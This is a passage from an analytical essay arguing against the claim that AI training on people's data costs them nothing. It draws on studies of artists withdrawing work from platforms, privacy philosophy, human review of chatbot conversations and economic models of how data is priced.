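The decline is probably real, but the 40 per cent figure is open to doubt because included contributors had been uploading more than twice as many photos as excluded ones, roughly 3 a month against 1.3. If everyone had lost interest and halved their uploads, the first group would have dropped by about 1.5 photos a month and the second by 0.65, and the researchers would have attributed the difference of about 0.85 to the release. They also tried a model that compares percentage changes, which largely avoids this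 problem. They report broadly similar results, but found that model sensitive to a few very prolific contributors.

Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an account from a co-author's business school, points out that nobody asked the photographers why they uploaded less. Comments on photography sites were mostly hostile. Many professionals thought Unsplash was exploiting people who had given it free work in return for exposure. A few hobbyists were happy to have their pictures used.

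### When a rival image generator arrives too

Two other studies found that artists posted less after a platform embraced AI, but in both cases the platform also launched an image generator that could compete with them.

DeviantArt, one of the largest sites for sharing art, launched its image generator, DreamUp, on November 11, 2022. It also included its members' artworks in AI training data unless the members opted out. After two days of protest, it announced that artworks were now excluded unless their creators opted in.

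Sijie Lin (not the Lin who ran the smartwatch experiment) compared 4,388 digital artists on the site with 559 artists who make physical objects such as jewellery and dolls in *Hiding From Generative AI* (2024). None of the artists used AI, and the site had featured work by all of them. After the launch, digital artists posted 21 per cent fewer works than expected from the comparison with craft artists. A simpler statistical method gives a fall of 12 per cent, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Among 1,467 artists who also used Instagram, digital artists did not post significantly less there.

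Lin attributes the fall to worries about copyright. Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had all become available in the previous four months, yet most artists on DeviantArt did not complain until they learned that their own work was in the training data by default. This is good evidence that training set off the protest. But the 21 per cent figure comes from comparing digital artists with craft artists. The default applied to both groups, which differed in how easily a generator could imitate or replace their work. The figure measures how much more the exposed artists reacted, not how much of that reaction was an objection to training.

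The Chinese site LOFTER, where people share illustrations and fan art, launched an image generator in March 2023 and took it offline within days. The Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026) summarises research on this episode by Runshan Fu of New York University and colleagues. Artists' activity fell by more than 15 per cent and stayed lower for at least six months, despite the tool's removal. Lin cites a 2023 draft of the same research, which put the fall at 40 to 50 per cent.

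LOFTER said it had trained its AI art generator only on open-source data. According to RADII's *Creatives in China Are Pissed About Lofter's A.I. Art Generator*, it also offered 10,000 yuan (about $1,440) for each work the tool copied, but many users were not satisfied. If the company was telling the truth, artists withdrew even though it hadn't trained on their work. They may not have believed the company, or may have been reacting to something else.

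The published version of the research, *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, favours the second explanation. It also covers Graffiti Kingdom, a Chinese art site where activity rose after it banned AI-generated pictures. The researchers conclude that artists respond to what a policy signals about a platform's commitment to human work.

A study of Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, gives some idea of the effect of competition alone. In October 2022 an outside company launched NovelAI, an image generator unusually good at this style. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) compared illustrators with comic artists, who were less exposed because early generators could not draw the same character consistently from panel to panel. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent, and by 14.3 per cent among those who linked to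 commercial pages such as paid subscriptions. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. Some illustrators may have suspected that NovelAI had been trained on their pictures, so competition may not explain all of the 10.1 per cent fall.

| Site | Did the site release users' work for training? | Did a new image generator arrive at the same time? | Fall in uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplash, to August 2022 | Yes, but only for the included group | No | 34% |
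| DeviantArt | Yes, by default, for both groups | Yes | 21% |
| LOFTER | No, according to the company | Yes | More than 15% |
| Pixiv | Not part of the event studied | Yes, from an outside company | 10.1% |

To tell whether artists object to training itself or fear competition from AI, researchers would need a site that released only some artists' work while all the artists faced the same competition. Unsplash comes closest, since the public had little access to capable image generators for the first two years after the release, and any that appeared would have threatened photographers whether or not their work was included.

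The studies in the table used different methods and samples, so their percentages can't be used to rank motives. Kim and colleagues found that the most prolific 1 per cent of illustrators reacted far more than others. Lin studied only artists whose work DeviantArt had featured, so the figure for all DeviantArt artists may be lower.

### Meta and its European users

Few people who post family news and holiday photos welcome AI training on their posts either. In a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany published by the privacy group noyb (2025), only 7 per cent wanted the company to use their personal data to train AI. The figure was 10 per cent among men and 4 per cent among women.

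Meta had planned to begin this training in Europe in 2024. It paused the plan that June after noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*. In April 2025 it revived the plan. It said it would notify users in its apps and by email, give them an opt-out link, and honour the objections it had already received, according to Decision Marketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy*. Training began the next month. The material includes adults' public posts, comments, photos and videos from Facebook and Instagram, however old.

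Only 40 per cent of Instagram users in the survey remembered the notice in the app, and only 39 per cent of Facebook users remembered the email. Most people had heard about the plan, often from other sources, but 27 per cent had not. From that share, noyb estimates that 68.5 million of Meta's 274 million or more users in the European Union never knew about it. The estimate assumes that users in other countries were as well informed as Germans.

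The group commissioned the survey during a legal dispute with Meta, partly over whether users could reasonably expect the training, so a low figure helped its case. The 7 per cent also counts only people who want the training, so the other 93 per cent includes anyone who doesn't care either way as well as those who object. Still, the result fits the broader European polls, in which large majorities opposed training without permission.

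Some users protested in ways that took almost no effort. In September 2024, hundreds of thousands of people shared an Instagram post headed "Goodbye Meta AI", which declared that Meta could not use their data. The declaration had no legal effect. Peukert and colleagues note that some artists instead moved from Instagram to sites that promised to keep their work from AI developers. One such site, Cara, reportedly grew from about 40,000 users to 650,000 in about a week in June 2024.

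Protest has sometimes changed a company's terms. In July 2025 WeTransfer, a service for sending large files, published terms that would have let it use customers' files to improve machine-learning models for content moderation. Within days of an outcry on social media, it removed the wording and said it did not train AI on customers' files. WeTransfer and DeviantArt both gave way much faster than Meta, perhaps because their users could leave more easily. People who leave Facebook can't take their friends with them, while WeTransfer's customers can send their files through another service.

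### People who found out late

Many people learn that their work or posts were used for training only after it has happened. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints and fears about AI. They found about 575,000 such posts, including 73,815 about privacy and 8,091 about training without consent.

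One person was horrified to discover that a platform had been supplying two years of their posts and comments to an AI company. Another planned to leave an email service they had used for 20 years after learning that using one of its features meant letting the provider train on all their emails. A third kept a dated list of privacy settings because app updates repeatedly switched them back. A fourth complained that they could opt out only after sending the company screenshots proving that its AI held their personal information.

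Training accounted for only 1.4 per cent of the posts about harm from AI, and 11 per cent of those about privacy. Leaks and exposure of personal information came up more than four times as often. These counts are rough, because about 30 per cent of the posts the model picked out in a test were not about harm from AI. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general population. The study is therefore better evidence of what upsets people than of how many are upset.

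Interviews give more detail about people who object but carry on. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. One, whom they call Maddie, had realised that AI developers were probably training on her research blogs, and felt she had no say in it. Another, Fiona, had worked as a paid content moderator without knowing that her decisions were training an AI system.

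The researchers describe some of these people as "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data if they knew about the training and had a real chance to refuse. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that developers were training AI on her online community's posts. She felt she could only leave the community or accept the training. She stayed, but said nobody should take this as consent. The researchers recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums, so their interviewees probably cared more about the issue than most people do.

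### Websites that turn crawlers away

Website owners can refuse on a larger scale by listing unwelcome bots in a robots.txt file. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news media, checked these files at 504 news publishers and reports figures for 2026 in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

| Crawler | Operator and purpose | Publishers refusing it |
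|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl, a public archive that AI developers use for training | 41.3% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | 38.1% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | 37.5% |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI, search | 20.0% |
| bingbot | Microsoft, search | 1.2% |

About half the publishers (50.9 per cent) refused none of the 63 bots the council tracks, while 24.2 per cent refused more than 20. Many publishers distinguish between training and search. Nearly twice as many refused OpenAI's training crawler as refused its search crawler, and hardly any refused Bing's. Search crawlers copy pages too, so publishers seem to mind the lack of payment or traffic more than the copying.

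These are companies' decisions about their own property. A woman whose divorce was reported in a local newspaper benefits by accident if the paper blocks crawlers, but she will probably not hear about it if the paper sells the same articles to an AI developer.

### Privacy and the other motives

An artist who stops uploading work could have any of several motives, which call for different remedies. Payment might satisfy someone worried about income, and a credit line might satisfy someone who wants recognition. Someone with a copyright objection wants companies to ask first, and may say yes. Someone worried about privacy wants to keep particular facts or pictures from particular people or uses, so payment and credit don't help. Someone who dislikes AI doesn't want to help build it on any terms.

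The evidence is strongest for income as a motive. On Unsplash, photographers looking for paid work reacted most. Contributors whose photos were included in the training data were three times as likely as those whose photos were not to join Unsplash+, a later service that pays photographers and bans AI training. But they had been more active from the start, so more of them might have joined anyway. On Pixiv, commercial illustrators cut back more than others.

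Concerns about copyright often accompany concerns about income. In January 2023 artists brought a class action against DeviantArt, Stability AI and Midjourney over the use of their work. In 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album to protest against a British proposal to let AI companies use copyrighted work without permission. In the LOFTER research, 93 per cent of artists' complaints concerned replacement by AI, poor quality or copyright, while 7 per cent concerned how the tool worked, and privacy was not among the main concerns.

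It is harder to tell how much people react because they want credit. Unsplash's licence already let people use photos without naming the photographer, so contributors who cared greatly about credit had reason to stay away from the start. There is clearer evidence of dislike of AI as a motive. An interviewee whom Ajmani and colleagues call Katie labelled data for a living, and stopped when a task required her to tag photographs of border crossings. The pictures were not of her, but she objected to what the system might do. In the LOFTER study, artists who were averse to AI reduced their activity more than others.

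People also mix up the motives when they describe protests. Ajmani and colleagues say that moderators made more than 8,000 Reddit communities private to protest the company's dealings with AI developers. The immediate cause was new charges for access to Reddit's data, which threatened apps that many moderators relied on. Rowe and colleagues classify training without consent as a privacy problem, but their definition includes artists who want payment for copied artwork.

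The Unsplash, DeviantArt and LOFTER studies therefore reveal little about privacy in the ordinary sense. A photograph of a mountain contains hardly any information about the person who took it. Unsplash's contributors had also already allowed anyone to use their photos, so if privacy is a matter of control, they had given up most of it before the release. Contextual integrity fits their reaction a little better, since they might have shared their photos expecting people to look at them or put them on a website. But that theory concerns personal information, and few of these photos contained any. The objections to training on Facebook posts and private emails have much more to do with privacy, but the evidence for them comes from surveys and comments, not measured changes in behaviour.

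Even so, the Unsplash result weakens the first premise of the no-cost claim, that people's choices show they value their data little. Unsplash contributors could learn about the training and easily withhold new work, and many withheld it. Few chatbot users report opting out of training, but that may be partly because they know little about it. If they knew more, they still might not react as strongly as photographers, because most of them don't earn a living from what they type.

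### What it costs to withdraw

People who withdraw usually lose something. An Unsplash contributor who uploads less gives up an audience, and one who is available for hire may also lose clients. Lin explains that on DeviantArt, well-known artists can earn tens of thousands of dollars a month, companies look for employees, and students build portfolios for art school. This may be why the digital artists Lin followed posted less but were not significantly more likely to stop entirely. Lin could not count artists who had closed their accounts before the data collection began.

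These losses can count as harms of AI training even when people choose them. A photographer who stops uploading her landscapes because she expects AI trained on them to compete with her is giving up some exposure now to avoid a larger loss later, much as a shopkeeper buys a lock. The price of the lock is a loss caused by burglary, even for shopkeepers who are never robbed. A defender of the no-cost claim can answer that training takes nothing from the photographer and that her loss is self-inflicted, but this would be a good answer only if she had no reason to stop uploading. If she is mistaken about the threat, she still loses her audience, though better information could have prevented it.

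Other people also lose when contributors upload less. Peukert and colleagues estimate that if Unsplash had released its whole catalogue for commercial AI, it would have received 39 per cent fewer new images over three years. The projection is rough because it assumes that all contributors would react like those in the 25,000-image set. Training doesn't use up existing photographs, but it may lead to fewer new ones, which qualifies the argument that data is non-rival.

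People often opt out too late to protect what they have already shared. Objecting to Meta's use of their data takes only a few minutes but, like ChatGPT's opt-out, does not undo training that has already happened. Datenschutz Hamburg (2025), the city's data protection authority, warns that nobody can currently remove the influence of data from a model already trained on it.

Meta may train its AI on information about people who have never had an account, because it also uses data bought from other companies (Datenschutz Hamburg, 2024). These people can object, but Meta may already have used their data by then.

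## Whether privacy is lost when only a machine reads the data

People whose posts a company has already used for training can't take them back. According to the second premise of the no-cost claim, they haven't lost any privacy, because no person reads the data in training. In full, the argument runs:

1. A person loses privacy only when a mind learns something about them.
2. When a company trains a model on a person's data, no mind learns anything about them.
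3. Therefore training does not take away any of that person's privacy.

Step 1 is a version of the access account, so anyone who thinks privacy is a matter of control will reject it. Step 2 is a factual claim about the software and about who else handles the data. The conclusion covers only privacy, so defenders of the no-cost claim must add that people who keep their privacy are not worse off in any other way. Some philosophers who accept step 1 deny this.

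### From surveillance to training data

Richard Posner gave the argument its best-known form in 2005, when he defended the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts electronic communications. TeachPrivacy, Solove's blog, quotes Posner's claim that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer "is not a sentient being". He thought the computers even protected privacy, because they searched the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value, so officers never read most of the rest.

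City Journal's *Talking Sense on Spying* defends the NSA on similar grounds, and jokes that people who feel violated must think they are interesting enough to excite a silicon chip. But it concedes that the programme probably broke American surveillance law. Someone can therefore agree with Posner about privacy and still think the agency had no right to collect the data.

Posner's argument fits AI training better than it fits the surveillance he was defending. The NSA's computers searched for messages to show an officer, so every message they scanned had some chance of reaching a human reader. Training software does not pick out messages for anyone to read. But AI companies also run safety systems that flag some chats for staff, much as the NSA's computers flagged messages for officers.

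The same reasoning supports regulating what models produce and leaving training data largely alone. Daniel Castro argues for this policy in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank whose Center for Data Innovation he directs. He argues that models learn statistical relationships and do not store documents in retrievable form, and that developers can hardly remove a single item's influence after training. He therefore thinks governments should forbid systems to disclose non-public personal information, and regulators should treat violations like any other unauthorised disclosure. He also warns that strict rules on public data would push AI development into other countries.

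However, Castro also addresses inputs, proposing legal protection for developers who respect websites' machine-readable opt-outs, filter sensitive personal information out of the data before training, and describe in general terms what they trained on. The filtering condition implies that training on sensitive details carries some risk. The proposal concerns publicly available data, so it does not by itself justify training on private conversations.

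### Three diaries

Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends the access account with a story about a diary. Its owner leaves it in a café, returns half an hour later, and finds it on a stranger's table. The stranger has not opened it and hands it back. The owner has no control over the diary for those 30 minutes but, in Macnish's view, loses no privacy.

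Three variations on this story come closer to AI training:

- A machine copies every page while the owner is away, and nobody ever opens the copy.
- A machine puts the copy in an archive that anyone can search, though nobody has looked at it yet.
- A machine uses the diary to adjust the weights of a language model and then deletes the copy. The model usually produces nothing recognisable, but now and then it reproduces a line.

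| What happens to the diary | Control account | Access account | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, never opened | Privacy lost at the moment of copying | No loss | Probable breach, because a diary is not meant to go to anyone |
| Copied into a searchable archive | A greater loss, because more people could read it | No loss until someone reads it | Clear breach |
| Reduced to statistical traces | Privacy lost at the moment of copying | Loss only if someone reads a line and learns something about the owner | Probable breach at copying, and another if a line reaches a stranger |

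The verdicts in the last column depend on whether a machine can be a recipient. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes contextual integrity in a way that allows it to be one. The paper lists whom the information is about, who sends it, which "person or system" receives it, what type it is, and what rule normally governs its transmission. A flow of information can therefore break the norms of its setting even if nobody reads it. Under Nissenbaum's method, the next step is to judge whether the new flow serves the purposes of that setting, and other values, well enough to justify the breach. A public blog post would be judged differently from a diary, because its author expects strangers to read it and search engines to copy it. Many authors dispute whether their expectations extend to AI training.

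A real company has to copy and store text before training on it, and often keeps it for years afterwards. Some employees could open a stored chat during that time, and the chat also leaves traces in the model. The diary in the third case seems the safest, but it leaves out this storage. Common Crawl's archive resembles the second case, except that most of its pages were already public.

Access theorists can accept an exception when a model reproduces lines from its training data. *Five ways LLMs expose your personal data* (Northeastern Global News, 2025) points out that memorised information can reach someone who was never meant to see it. On the access account, the owner may then lose privacy years after training, when a stranger's prompt produces the line. But the stranger must also be able to tell whom the line is about. In *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, Elliott and Soifer (2022)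 imagine a woman who has to go out in public with only a small towel. She may do best to wrap it round her head, so that people who see her body will not know whose it is. Similarly, someone who reads a line about an unnamed person's illness may learn nothing about anyone in particular.

### Possible and actual access

Philosophers disagree most about the searchable archive, because anyone could look up the owner's secrets but no one has. In a footnote to "The Right to Privacy" (1975), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that can see through walls. The people next door have lost control, because shutting their doors no longer stops him from looking at them. Thomson thought he would not violate their right to privacy until he pointed the device at their house.

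Thomson also doubted that there was a single right to privacy. According to *Doubts About the Right to Privacy*, Pomona College's course notes on her article, she included some rights that limit how people acquire information and some that limit how they use it. A company that never looks at a person's chats might respect the limits on acquiring information but still violate the limits on using it.

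Julie Inness, whom Macnish considers the most thorough defender of the control account, thinks the access account wrongly treats real invasions of privacy as mere threats. In one of her examples, a woman sees a peeping Tom at her bedroom window and hides under the bed before he can see her, so he learns nothing about her. Inness argues that he has still invaded her privacy, because he has forced her to hide in a place that should be under her control.

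Macnish agrees that the man violates the woman's privacy, but only because he looks into a private room. Macnish treats her having to hide as a separate wrong. He suggests that people shout "you are invading my privacy" instead of "you are threatening my privacy" because it is quicker and has more impact.

Macnish may be right about the word, but people still lose something by hiding things, as the photographers did when they withheld their work from Unsplash. A person who doesn't ask a chatbot about a lump in her breast, because she can't tell who might see the question, keeps her secret but doesn't get an answer.

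Defenders of the control account can also make a concession without abandoning it. They can distinguish two kinds of control: having the power to decide whether anyone learns a fact, and being the person through whose choice others learn it. The owner of the unopened diary has lost the first kind, but no one has yet learned a secret against her will. If only the second kind matters to privacy, the control account agrees with Macnish about the café. The two accounts would still disagree about confiding in a friend. On Macnish's view, someone who shows a friend a personal letter gives up some privacy in return for intimacy, whereas on the revised control account she gives up none. The revision helps the second premise because it removes the most obvious objection to machine copying.

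### Harm without a reader

Even if Macnish is right about the diary, it does not follow that individuals are unharmed. In another version of the café story, the stranger hasn't read the diary but guesses from its famous owner's face that it contains something scandalous. The stranger pretends to have read it and demands £100,000 for her silence. The owner's privacy is intact, but Macnish thinks this is worse than if the stranger had read the diary out of curiosity and never mentioned it. He concludes that taking control of someone's information can harm them more than violating their privacy.

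Macnish's other argument is about incentives. While the owner controls the diary, they decide what to do with it, gain from revealing it and suffer if that goes wrong. When somebody else takes control, that person can decide and gain while the harm falls on the owner. An AI company is in a similar position. It gains from keeping and using conversations, while much of the damage from a leak would fall on the people in them. The comparison isn't exact, because users also get a better product and a leak would harm the company's reputation.

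The unopened diary also owes its innocence to the words "nobody ever opens the copy", which nobody can know while the copy exists. If the chance that someone opens it in a given year is p, and this chance stays the same, then:

chance that someone opens it within n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance that someone reads a stored chat is 1 per cent each year, the chance over 20 years is about 18 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, and the true figure could be far lower. But the risk grows for as long as the chat is stored, so a user can't assume that no one will ever read it just because no one has yet. Deleting the copy stops the risk from growing, so the length of storage matters even to people who think privacy is lost only when a person reads the data.

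Posner's later work raises another problem for the no-cost claim. In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, a 2008 essay, he separates the wish to conceal information for its own sake from the fear that others will use it. He imagines a woman who learns that a stranger in a remote country saw nude photographs taken of her in secret, and that the photographs were then destroyed. She suffers no practical harm, but Posner counts her distress as a harm even if it has no rational basis. A person did see the pictures in his example, but if irrational distress counts, then the distress of someone who learns that a machine copied her diary seems to count too. Only people who find out and mind suffer this harm, and for many of them it may be slight.

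### Whether software can be a reader

Step 2 of the argument assumes that AI systems have no minds that could learn anything. Elliott and Soifer defend a version of this assumption by comparing AI with a neighbour's cat. Most people mind much less if the cat watches them at home than if its owner does. Elliott and Soifer explain the difference by saying that we want privacy to influence how others see us, and a cat does not attach meaning to what it sees. They think data-gathering systems don't either. In their view, a company that stores information about someone puts that person's privacy at risk but does not violate it.

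Elliott and Soifer accept that AI systems can harm people even when no human reads their data. An algorithm could lower someone's credit rating and prevent them from getting a mortgage without anyone forming an opinion of them. Elliott and Soifer call this damage to the person's security, as distinct from their privacy.

Schneier, in *Surveillance by Algorithm*, uses a dog to argue the opposite. Undressing in front of a dog is not embarrassing, partly because the dog can't remember the details or tell anyone. A computer can store what it records and pass it on to people. Schneier therefore rejects the NSA's practice of counting data as "collected" only once someone looks at it, and says that Google defended its scanning of Gmail for advertising similarly. The two comparisons are compatible, because a database has no opinion of anyone, like a cat, but keeps records that people can open. Schneier's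 objection is strong for stored chats and weaker for a trained model, because people usually can't recover a particular person's words from the model.

Elliott and Soifer wrote several months before the release of ChatGPT, and the comparison with cats fits today's models less well. Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, in which a system merely acquires information, from strong access, in which some subject perceives or understands it. They suggest that AI agents may be capable of strong access fairly soon if it requires understanding what the information means, but that this is less likely in the near future, though not impossible, if it requires conscious experience.

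When a current chatbot answers the man's message, it can work out that his mother has diabetes, which foods she should avoid and what complications to watch for. By any test based on performance, it has understood the message, though nobody knows whether it has any experience of understanding. During training, by contrast, the software only adjusts weights to improve its predictions, and usually nobody can recover the mother's diagnosis from them. Step 2 is therefore better supported for training than for conversation or for software that uses a language model to sort and summarise stored chats.

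A commentary from the American Civil Liberties Union argues that a smarter eavesdropper matters because it can evaluate more material and flag or keep more useful information, not because intelligence decides what counts as an invasion of privacy. On this view, better models make automated reading more worrying whether or not they have minds. emptysqua.re's *What Does Privacy Mean Now*, a blog post about government surveillance, adds that a language model can deduce secrets from what millions of strangers post openly, which a person would not have had time to do.

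### Human review of conversations

People do read some of the conversations, which is the simplest objection to step 2. At least five large companies have used human reviewers, and users put a far higher price on avoiding human review than on avoiding training alone.

| Company | What people have reviewed | Reported conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some conversations with ChatGPT | No usernames, but some personal details get through |
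| Anthropic | Some conversations with Claude | Opting out of training does not exempt flagged or reported chats |
| Google | Some conversations with Gemini | Google warns users about reviewers; under its 2025 policy it kept reviewed chats for three years |
| Meta | Contractors rate conversations with Meta AI | Contractors told Business Insider in 2025 that they saw names and phone numbers; Meta said it limits the personal information they see |
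| Amazon | Staff and contractors listened to recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa | Bloomberg reported the practice in 2019; Amazon said it reviewed an extremely small sample |

The entries show that reviewers have two separate jobs. Some rate replies so that developers can improve a model, and users who opt out of training should avoid most of this review. Others investigate possible abuse, which may continue even if a user opts out. The entries do not show which company reviews the most, because they come from company documents and press reports of different dates.

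Reviewers probably see only a small share of conversations. If 500 contractors each read 100 ChatGPT conversations a day, 250 days a year, they would read 12.5 million a year. If each conversation came from a different person, that would cover about 1.4 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million users. The workload is a guess, and the true share could be several times higher or lower, but even 1 per cent of users would be nine million people a year.

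Defenders of the second premise can answer that most of these readings don't reduce anyone's privacy either. A contractor who doesn't know the man's name learns only that somebody's mother has diabetes, so she is as unrecognisable as the woman with the towel round her head. This answer works for most chats, but it fails when a name, an employer or a small town is left in the text.

Castro's policy does not cover human review, because the model produces no output when a contractor opens a chat. Limits on who may open stored conversations and how long companies keep them would protect people from human review better than rules about what models may disclose.

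The second premise holds at most for training, and the no-cost claim needs it to cover more than that. On the access account, adjusting a model's weights takes no privacy from anyone unless the model later reproduces something that a reader can connect to a person. Defenders of the other two accounts can reasonably dispute even this. But companies also store the conversations, let software act on them and show some to reviewers, and none of those steps is harmless just because no mind reads the data during training.

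## Why one person's data sells for almost nothing

The third premise of the no-cost claim is that one person's data adds almost nothing to a model and that using it takes nothing away. Even where that is true, the person's loss may not be small, because the price of their data depends on what it adds to everyone else's, while their loss depends on what a company can do with all the data combined.

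### What non-rival data does and doesn't show

Data is non-rival, so any number of firms can train software on the same million labelled photographs. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) argue that sharing data widely can therefore be very valuable. Their example is software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. If every developer can use images from every hospital, rather than each hospital using only its own small sample, doctors everywhere can make better diagnoses, and each hospital still has its images.

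Developers also tend to gain less from each extra record as they collect more. Jones and Tonetti cite a study of Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on a product. At that rate, adding another week to 100 weeks of data would improve a company's forecast by about half a per cent. One person's share of a chatbot's training data is far smaller than 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also cite a study that found little evidence that search engines gave more accurate results when they kept records of past searches for longer.

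However, using non-rival data can still harm the person it describes, even though the data remains available to others. If a burglar copies a house key, the owner's key still works, but the owner is worse off. Jones and Tonetti say their model leaves out firms that use data to charge some customers more or to refuse insurance to people with high health risks. They consider these effects important and do not claim to have counted all the costs and benefits of sharing data.

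### The last record and all the records

Economists call the amount that one more item adds to a total its marginal contribution. For one person's data, it is:

marginal contribution = (value of everyone's data) − (value of everyone's data except this person's)

Suppose 20 households share the code to the front door of their building. A burglar who has bought the code from one household would pay a second nothing for it, because he already has it. Yet the first sale makes all 20 households less safe, including any that would have refused to sell.

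Artists are in a similar position. If a company removed one illustrator's pictures from an image generator's training data, the generator would compete with her just as well, and she would still lose any commissions she now loses to it. The company could build the generator only because it had pictures from a great many illustrators, so the tiny effect of removing hers is a poor measure of what training has cost her.

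A data externality is the effect that one person's decision to share data has on other people. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how these effects can lower the price of data. In the paper's model, an online platform profits from predicting things about its users, who would rather be less predictable. The simplest example has two users with almost identical traits. The first doesn't much mind being predicted and sells her data. The platform then knows almost everything about the second user, so he has little privacy left to protect and will sell his data for almost nothing. Once he is selling, the first user's data is worth little too, so the platform can buy both users' data for almost nothing, however much the second user values his privacy.

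*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a low price for any one person's data is rational, given what others have already disclosed. This explanation does not require anyone to be ignorant, careless or swayed by a default. A fully informed person who cares a great deal about privacy might therefore accept a few cents, which is another reason not to infer people's values from their choices.

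### A hundred people with the same trait

The effect is easiest to see in a simple case of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. Suppose that n people share a trait, such as how much they would pay for insurance. The buyer doesn't know what it is, and this uncertainty has a variance of 1. Each person can sell one noisy signal of the trait, meaning a measurement with a random error, also with a variance of 1. The errors are independent, so they partly cancel out when the buyer combines the signals:

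fall in uncertainty if all n people sell = n/(n + 1)

fall in uncertainty if one person refuses = (n − 1)/n

what the last seller adds = n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/n = 1/(n(n + 1))

Suppose also that each person's loss equals the fall in the buyer's uncertainty about them, so someone the buyer can predict perfectly loses 1. If everyone else sells, a person who refuses avoids only the last of these three amounts. She will therefore accept any payment above that amount, and a buyer who can make take-it-or-leave-it offers has no reason to pay more.

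| People selling | Loss to each person | Price paid to each | Total the buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With 100 sellers, each person loses about 10,000 times what they receive. The buyer pays less in total for 100 people's data than for one person's. Someone who refuses to sell still loses 0.99 and gets no payment.

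The example's most important assumption is that being predicted harms people by a known amount. Because the example assumes this harm, it can't show that data collection harms anyone. It shows only that data can sell for very little even when the loss is large.

The people also have identical traits. If their traits were unrelated, other people's data would reveal nothing about the seller. Everyone would then receive 0.50 for a loss of 0.50, as in the first row, and the price would be a good measure of the loss. Real people are somewhere between these two cases.

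Finally, each person expects the others to sell. If all 100 refused, the buyer would have to offer the first seller up to 0.50. People would therefore be in a much stronger position if they could agree to hold out together, but a buyer might still get their data cheaply. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) describes a "divide and conquer" strategy in which the buyer approaches people in turn and each offer stands only if the earlier ones were accepted. In the example, the first person would receive 0.50, the second 0.17 and the third 0.08. The buyer would pay 0.99 for all 100 signals, about what one person would lose, while the sellers together would lose 99.

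### Efficient markets and fair shares

An economist could call this market efficient even though every seller loses. Acemoglu and colleagues judge efficiency by adding the buyer's gains to the users' losses. They assume that the buyer gains 1 from each unit of reduced uncertainty. If people also value their privacy at 1, the buyer gains 99 and the sellers lose 99, so there is no overall loss. But the claim that people lose nothing by giving up privacy is about the sellers, so this efficiency does not support it.

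If people value their privacy at more than their information is worth to the buyer, the sale does more harm than good overall, but it may still go ahead. With 100 identical people, the buyer profits until those people value their privacy at 10,000 times what the information is worth to the buyer.

The market can do more harm than good even when people are far from identical. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two groups of ten people, where the first group values its privacy at 0.9. If the second group values its privacy at 5, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.08 between people in different groups, where 0 means unrelated, is enough for this to happen. They also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

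Paying people for their marginal contribution is only one way to divide the value of data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes another, the Shapley value, which is the average of what a person adds on arrival across every possible order in which the contributors could arrive. The amount a person adds falls from a great deal if they arrive first to almost nothing if they arrive last. In the example, all 100 people contribute equally and the buyer gains 99, so each would receive 0.99.

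Mark Zuckerberg is therefore probably right that individual creators overestimate what their content is worth, if worth means marginal contribution, but that doesn't settle what a fair share would be. A company has no commercial reason to pay people the Shapley value when they will accept less, and whether to pay by marginal contribution or by Shapley value is a moral choice.

### What other people's data can't reveal

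Other people's data reveals some facts about a person much better than it reveals other facts. In the model by Bergemann and colleagues, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, which uses it to set prices. If the intermediary removes the names, each consumer's payment falls towards zero as the number of consumers grows. The total paid to consumers stays below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's profit keeps rising. If the intermediary keeps the names, and consumers have some tastes of their own, each payment stays above zero however large the market becomes, because other people's data can't reveal those individual tastes.

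Data externalities can explain only part of the low price of chatbot conversations, because other people's chats don't reveal everything about a person. They might help a company guess that a man who asks for low-sugar dinners has a diabetic relative, but they wouldn't reveal the name of the town where his mother lives. If he gives that away for nothing, it is more likely because he doesn't know what happens to it, doesn't mind, or never found the opt-out setting.

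These models also concern companies that profit from predicting individuals. A chatbot company trains its model mainly to produce good replies, so the loss of 0.99 does not apply to AI training in general. It is more relevant when a company uses the data to choose advertisements or set prices, or when another firm uses the trained model to judge people.

### The job applicants

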